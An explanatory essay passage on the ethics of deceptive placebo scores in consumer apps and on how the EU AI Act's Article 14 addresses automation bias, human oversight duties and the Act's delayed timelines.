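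The main moral objection to placebo scores is that they work by controlling what people believe without asking them. Someone who buys a sleep tracker wants to know how they slept, and a made-up score doesn't tell them, even if it makes them feel better. A defender can answer that people may consent in advance to some deception, as patients do when they join a drug trial knowing they may get a sugar pill. An app could ask users whether it may sometimes round their scores up. This respects their choice, but it weakens the placebo, because they will wonder whether each good score has been rounded up.

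Placebo scores also make the real scores less informative. Suppose someone sleeps well on 60 percent of nights, and the app reports a good night after all of those and half of the others. A user who knows this should be only 75 percent confident (0.6 / 0.8) in a good report, whereas accurate reports would justify certainty. A company that keeps its placebo scores secret avoids this problem only until someone finds out, and then users have reason to doubt its other products too.

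Designers can sometimes get the benefit without deceiving users. Azevedo and colleagues' wristband calmed people who had no reason to think its beat was their own heartbeat. A slow vibration might work just as well if a company described it accurately, and the company could test that before choosing to mislead anyone.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, addresses automation bias by name. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, but not most film recommenders and shopping sites. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The company that develops the system must supply it in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override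 it and "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They point out that it calls for awareness of the bias but doesn't regulate the bias itself. Evidence on warnings suggests that awareness often won't be enough. When Wilson and colleagues told people which way an anchor would push their answers, the anchor still pushed their answers in that direction.

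The Act also places the awareness duty on providers, although over-reliance occurs in the organisations that use the systems, called deployers in the Act. Motivation and working conditions contribute to over-reliance, as does design. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but the clause on automation bias doesn't apply to them. The Act also doesn't cover people who rely on a system too little, as the fact-checkers did.

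Laux and Ruschemeier expect enforcement to be difficult, because proving that someone relied too much on a system requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. The random-error test could help with part of this, because a provider could use it to measure the observed weight without knowing any correct answers. Calculating the warranted weight would require correct answers, unless the provider already knows the score is worthless, in which case any weight is too much.

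The EU has postponed these duties because technical standards and national supervision were not ready in time, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates for safety, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The regulation also relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it.

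The standards will matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one standard on quality management had appeared for high-risk systems, and the others were still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the latest research on automation bias, which would give providers more specific guidance than a duty to make people aware of the bias.
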